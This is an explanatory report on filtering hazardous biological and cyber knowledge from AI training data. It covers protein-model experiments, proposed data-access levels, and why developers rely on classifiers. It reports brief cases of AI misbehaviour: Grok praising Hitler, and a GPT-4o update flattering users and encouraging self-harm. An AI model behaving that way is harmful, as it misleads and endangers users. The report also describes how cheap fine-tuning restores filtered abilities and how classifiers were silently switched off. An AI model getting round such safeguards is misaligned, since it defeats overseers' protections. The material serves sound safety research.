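| Model size (weights) | Mutation effects (correlation) | Contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | No clear change | −1.6 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.7 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.8 |

For non-viral proteins, the filtered models predicted mutation effects about as well as the unfiltered ones. At the two largest model sizes, they predicted contacts slightly better, by 0.6 to 0.7 points, perhaps because non-viral proteins made up more of their training.

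The filter's effect grew with model size on all three tests, as it did in the language models trained by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues. On the mutation test, it grew because the filtered models improved less with size on viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, correlation on these proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones, or about 36 percent as much, with a wide margin of error (13 to 60 percent). On other proteins, both gained about 0.23.

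The losses behind these averages varied a lot between virus families. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the measured loss on the first test. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss on the mutation test. Some other families hardly changed. The researchers attribute this partly to the unfiltered models having learned retroviruses best, so their scores on that family had the furthest to fall. A developer who filters out viruses wants the model to be bad at the most dangerous ones, and a drop in the average score doesn't guarantee that.

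The study has other limits, most of which the researchers point out. They trained only one model for each setting. ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than other protein models, so removing the data might hurt a stronger design more, or less. They trained for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and the gap was still widening when they stopped, so full training would probably have made the filter look more effective. None of the tests measures whether a model could help someone cause harm, and nobody has worked out how a change in these scores would affect that risk.

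Someone with the relevant data could restore the performance lost to filtering for less than about $80 of computing, even in the largest model, although the cost rose with model size.

Filtering looked more robust in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered language models were still behind the unfiltered one after the longest fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The main difference is how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored, rather than its price. The ESM-2 researchers estimate that one of those language-model runs would now cost about 50 dollars in chip time, if the attacker already had suitable text.

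The researchers don't offer a full explanation, but they note that their estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data. They consider this reasonable for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but say it may not hold for other kinds of model. Public protein databases are already sorted and labelled by organism, which made the filter easy to build, whereas dangerous knowledge in text has no such catalogue. The tests also differ, since one study measured predictions about proteins and the other used exam questions, so the exact size of the gap doesn't mean much.

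### Controlling the data at its source

A filter on an open-weight model offers limited protection if the missing data is free to download. The ESM-2 researchers conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on hazardous biological data after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering.

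The most detailed plan, in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much the data might help a model learn something dangerous. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* by an overlapping group, argues for governing such data.

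| Level | What it covers, in outline | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses of eukaryotes | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that threaten animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that threaten people | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse | Users who pass screening in advance |

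At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. Training large AI models inside one would be new and would need far more computing power. For the most hazardous data, the trained model's weights would also stay inside the environment.

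The proposal is meant to avoid perceived flaws in existing US research rules. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs much of the current oversight, is also the largest funder of the research. The rules would bind private companies as well as government grantees, and would be specific enough that a scientist could look up the right level without debating what is "reasonably anticipated", a phrase in current policy. NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists can rarely appeal, so the plan includes guaranteed deadlines and an appeal to a neutral body.

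Part of the argument for controlling the data is that developers currently have to guess which data is risky. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance, so some developers voluntarily exclude viral data. Anyone else can still train models on whatever remains online. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to keep their access but objects to posting the data where nobody can track who downloads it. Controls could also favour openness. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release models with less worry if the data needed to misuse them were hard to get. Producing new laboratory data on pathogens takes money and expertise, while computing and code are easy to come by, so the data is a natural place for controls.

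The biggest weakness is that the scheme covers only newly created data. Sequences that are already public would stay public, including the ones that undid the filter in ESM-2. The plan therefore relies on future data being more hazardous than existing data. That could well be true of laboratory measurements of how viruses behave, which the upper levels focus on.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels assume a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability in order to acquire it. They also acknowledge that several existing models predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If models can generalise widely from ordinary sequences, the levels would need revising. The ESM-2 study is mildly encouraging. When its researchers removed only some viruses, the 650-million-weight model got worse mainly at the families they had removed, which suggests that it couldn't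 easily make up for the missing families by learning from others. Whether that holds for much stronger models is an open question, as it is for text.

Access controls could also delay the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which should work once officials have recognised the outbreak. This may help less in the days before, when a laboratory has an odd sequence and nobody knows how serious it is. It also doesn't help scientists studying related viruses years before the outbreak, though a vaccine may depend on their work.

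Some researchers would prioritize other defenses over filtering data. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) calls resilience "the only viable defense" and argues that research should concentrate on responding quickly to an attack. "Only" seems too strong, because a country can restrict some data and also get faster at making vaccines. The two conflict mainly when vaccine makers need the restricted data.

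A parallel proposal would control access to the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts tools by risk and explains how to verify that users are legitimate. In a commentary for the same organisation, Jaime Yassif also supports managed access to high-risk data. The two approaches fit together reasonably well, since restricting a model is a weaker safeguard if anyone can train a substitute, as is restricting data if a model trained on it is free to download.

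Getting scientists to agree may be difficult. Responding to a request for comments, Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told the US government that it expected no consensus on which of several possible measures, including limits on training data, would work best. Getting governments to agree may be even harder, yet Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biology laboratories adopts similar rules. Even then, a government could train a model on data it had never published. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what models trained on proprietary or state-controlled data can do.

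## Why developers have mostly filtered content and not knowledge

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open removed viral sequences from the training data because they worried about what the models might help people do. Developers of leading language models share this worry and test their models extensively for such risks, but the filters they disclose mostly target offensive, private or illegal material. They may filter more than they disclose. Wei's post about Anthropic is the fullest explanation any of them has given for this focus. The other explanations come from outside researchers or are inferred from the companies' behavior.

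### Harm that nobody sees

When a chatbot writes something offensive, its developer finds out quickly. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how governments and companies could misuse AI safety methods, gives the example of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. After changes to its hidden instructions, including one to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler and gave antisemitic answers, and journalists soon reported it. The training data wasn't the cause, but a developer would hear about a badly filtered corpus in much the same way.

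A developer that removes slurs from its training data can count the slurs its model still produces, but one that removes weapons knowledge may never learn whether doing so prevented anything. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic could not be certain whether the people behind the 35 or so research efforts it found intended harm. The public heard about these cases only because the company published them.

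No developer has given this as a reason, and admitting it would be embarrassing. It may explain why weapons filters came later than toxicity filters. It doesn't explain much about OpenAI and Anthropic today, because both put a lot of work into biological tests and safeguards against an attack that hasn't happened. It might still lead them to favor classifiers, which at least record the requests they block.

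### Deciding what to remove

Most people can recognise an insult, but only an expert can judge which virology papers are dangerous. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic partly made this argument, suspecting that written rules don't capture harm well. O'Brien and colleagues add that trying to draw a precise line usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit.

The line between dangerous and harmless knowledge is especially hard to draw for single documents. Anthropic aimed the stricter protections it introduced in May 2025 at extended help with the whole process of making a weapon, not at single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. A classifier that monitors a conversation can detect when harmless questions add up to a weapons project, but a pretraining filter usually evaluates one document at a time, and each may be harmless by itself.

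Offensive text is hard to define too. Two of the toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier compared disagreed about most of the sentences that one of them flagged, but developers use such tools anyway. They can accept a vague definition of toxicity because they lose very little when they wrongly delete a forum post.

The survey of open-weight safety by Casper and colleagues supports a more specific version of this explanation. It describes 16 open technical problems, three of them about training data. On the evidence so far, the researchers conclude, filtering has lasting effects when it removes an entire domain of science or engineering. It doesn't when the target is a tendency such as toxicity, or a niche scientific topic. That is close to the dilemma Wei described, in which a narrow filter does little and a broad one removes a great deal of science. (Two of the survey's authors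 also led *Deep Ignorance*, which supplies part of the evidence.)

The survey also mentions the many languages of the web. A word list drawn from English papers would presumably miss the same facts in Russian or Chinese, so a developer of a multilingual model would also need experts who read those languages.

### Knowledge that customers pay for

Removing offensive content takes away little that customers want from a model, but many people buy access for science and programming. In its July 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic advertises better results than the previous model on all of its life-science tests, including gains of 10.2 percentage points in organic chemistry and 7.7 points in predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. A customer also praises the model's work on genomics. A broad filter on dangerous knowledge would probably weaken these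 abilities.

One reason Wei gave for not relying on filtering was to keep models useful to scientists. Wei didn't mention revenue, but a company presumably also doesn't want to make its product worse at something it advertises.

Some outside researchers also want to keep the knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes dual-use knowledge as valuable for legitimate science and warns that unlearning might damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the data with a special marker before each one. The model then learns both to refuse a hazardous question and to predict its answer, which seems to help it tell hazardous questions from harmless ones. The method balanced safety and usefulness better than unlearning or ordinary refusal training. But the weights still contain the knowledge, so the method is a poor substitute for filtering if the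 developer plans to publish them.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifier blocked nearly all biology questions, which must have lost the company some customers. This is evidence against a purely commercial explanation. But Anthropic could end that loss by adjusting the classifier, and it might be less willing to accept a loss that lasted until the next model.

### Safeguards around the model

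Wei's other main reason was that Anthropic trusts its classifiers more than a training-data filter. This explanation has the best support, because a closed-weight developer can watch conversations, block some of them and update the rules.

It also assumes that the classifiers are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody was alerted. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could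 not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own staff or from people the company had asked to attack the model, so there is little sign that anyone took advantage. Still, Wei's post recommending the classifiers dates from the same eleven months. A setting can't switch off a pretraining filter, so even a weak one would have kept working.

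O'Brien and colleagues note that classifiers probably won't stop every attack, so having other safeguards is a better reason to give filtering lower priority than to skip it.

### The cost of finding out

Measuring a filter's effect requires training one model with the filter and one without, and Biderman said that most academic and nonprofit groups can't afford such work. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

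For a large company, cost can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic has already trained pairs of medium-sized models, and screening the data adds little to the cost of training. Measuring exactly what a toxicity filter does also requires paired runs, yet developers adopted toxicity filters anyway.

Cost probably matters more when the knowledge is valuable. A company can delete pornography without a careful experiment, since it has little to lose. Before deleting a large part of biology from its best model's training data, it would want good evidence that the filter works at that scale, and experiments on small models may not provide it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

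### When developers began to treat the danger as real

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under its baseline protections, which included training them to refuse requests for help with weapons. Anthropic had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 needed nothing stricter, though it thought near-future models might. It then launched Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard without having determined that the model required it.

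Other companies reached similar judgments that year. Google DeepMind, in a model card quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, warned that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in the coming months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an outside study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

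Developers choose pretraining data well before they release a model, so they chose the data for these models before they made these announcements. For most earlier models, a weapons filter would have protected against a danger that the companies' own tests hadn't found, while offensive output was already an everyday problem. None of the three companies has given this as its reason for not filtering, but it is a fairly natural inference from the dates.

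Late recognition of the danger is a good explanation for the years before 2025 but a poor one for 2026. The main evidence against it is that OpenAI was already filtering CBRN material for GPT-4o in 2024. Filtering also wasn't among the protections that Anthropic announced in May 2025. Anthropic has released many models since then and has had time to change its approach, but Wei's post describes a decision against relying on filtering.

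### Cybersecurity, where attack and defence overlap

Cybersecurity shows how hard it can be to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. When a flaw in a popular program is announced publicly, the people who maintain the program learn what to fix, and attackers learn how to get into any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Both need to understand how programs handle memory, passwords and network connections, and so do ordinary programmers who want to avoid such flaws. A model trained with all of this filtered out would write bad software.

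Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking when it is so closely intertwined with defence. There is little public evidence on this. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they filtered out of their models, and the larger models fell further behind at predicting text about it. But predicting articles about security is very different from breaking into a computer. No developer of a leading model appears to have published the results of filtering cybersecurity out of its pretraining data.

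Anthropic has tried gentler methods than filtering pretraining data. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training, but gives no details of the method or its success. Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training the next two Opus models, 4.8 and 5, on cyber tasks. Avoiding those tasks is much weaker than a pretraining filter, because a model can still learn from the security text and code on the web.

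The table gives some results from Anthropic's own tests, with safeguards switched off. Mythos 5 is the stronger model that the company restricts to vetted partners.

| Test, score in percent | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in open-source software (targets with any success) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 |
| Turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
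| Simulated attacks with several stages | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 |

Opus 5 was much better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had avoided cyber training for both. The company attributes the improvement to better general ability. That seems right, and it suggests that developers would struggle to filter out hacking ability while keeping programming ability.

Opus 5 is still well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. Avoiding cyber training may have contributed to that gap, but Mythos 5 is a different model, so the comparison can't show how much. The UK AI Security Institute found less of a gap. An early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the institute's simulated network attacks, and completed one of them in eight out of ten attempts. (The simulated networks had no human defenders.)

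Anthropic's classifiers allow Opus 5 to search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, because people who have the source code are usually defending it. They block the same kind of search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users, because attackers more often work with those. Vetted security professionals can apply for exemptions. A pretraining filter couldn't make these distinctions, because the skill is much the same in each case and a developer choosing pretraining data doesn't know the future user's circumstances.

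Cybersecurity is therefore the strongest case for relying on safeguards around the model, and Anthropic has continued to take that approach. It described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released. The argument doesn't fully apply to biology, because weapons-related biology seems easier to separate from the rest of what a model needs to know. O'Brien and colleagues removed a lot of it from the training data, and general ability hardly changed. Nobody has shown that hacking knowledge can be removed with similarly little effect on programming ability.

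### The censorship objection

A method that prevents a model from learning about weapons could also prevent it from learning about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann argue that safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and give filtering as an example. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article on Chinese AI companies, which filter "problematic" information out of their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has also been developing a "mainstream values corpus" to train models on approved text.

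Censorship can spread to models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had shaped so much of the available text.

Filtering is more worrying than the other tools in one respect. People can see a refusal and look for a way around it, and Ball and Hackemann mention the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance". But if a model never read about an event, no jailbreak can extract information about it, and the user may not notice that anything is missing.

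The best reply to the concern that research on filtering weapons knowledge could help censors comes from Ball and Hackemann's own comparison of the methods. Filtering requires control of the pretraining process, enormous computing power and considerable expertise, while changing a chatbot's hidden instructions costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately. A censor will usually prefer the cheaper method or ban foreign models, as China has done. Chinese companies also already filter for political content, so they don't need research on filtering weapons knowledge to get the idea.

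This reply is good but incomplete. A government can order companies to bear the cost, and better classifiers would help it remove whole viewpoints, which a keyword list does badly. Ball and Hackemann want companies to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors, rather than stop safety research. Auditing would suit weapons filters well, since publishing a list of the removed subjects would be hazardous, but an auditor could check that a biology filter hadn't removed political content.

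No AI company seems to have cited censorship as a reason for not filtering, so the censorship objection is better understood as an argument about whether companies should filter.

### Developers who publish their weights

Some of these explanations don't apply to open-weight developers, who can't rely on deployment safeguards or recall a faulty model. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

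| Explanation | Has a developer given it? | Does it apply to open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse is hard to observe | No | Yes, even more, since nobody monitors private copies |
| Dangerous text is hard to define | Partly, by Anthropic's researchers | Yes |
| The knowledge is valuable | Yes, by Anthropic, as usefulness to scientists | Yes |
| Other safeguards work better | Yes, by Anthropic | No |
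| Fair tests are expensive | No, mainly by outside researchers | Yes, especially for small developers |
| The danger seemed remote until 2025 | No | Yes, and for longer, since these models are less capable |

We might therefore expect open-weight developers to filter more, and there are some signs that they do. In its study of protein models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls filtering "one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models". *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI's blog post about the study, says developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing weights. But gpt-oss is the only major open-weight language model discussed so far whose developer has publicly described a weapons filter. Casper and colleagues say it is common to block websites full of adult or toxic content. If AISI counts that as filtering, its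 claim is easy to believe, but it is little evidence that developers filter out weapons knowledge.

At least one open-weight developer treats the knowledge itself as the problem. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the models of that name, describes dual-use and specific military knowledge as generally considered inherently harmful in a model for the public. The developers tested the normal models and versions with refusals removed, and none gave useful dual-use information in the cases they tried. Testing without refusals is right for open-weight models because users can remove refusals too. The tests can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge because of a filter or because they weren't very capable.

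Other open-weight developers may doubt that a filter's effect would last, since an attacker with suitable data can fine-tune a model cheaply. Small developers may be unable to afford the experts a filter requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends shared filters, which would help these developers.

Many developers may not filter out dangerous knowledge because they haven't measured what an altered copy of their model could do. Without that measurement, they have little reason to pay for a filter and may never have considered one. Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models contain no tests of what happens when somebody tampers with the weights. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release.
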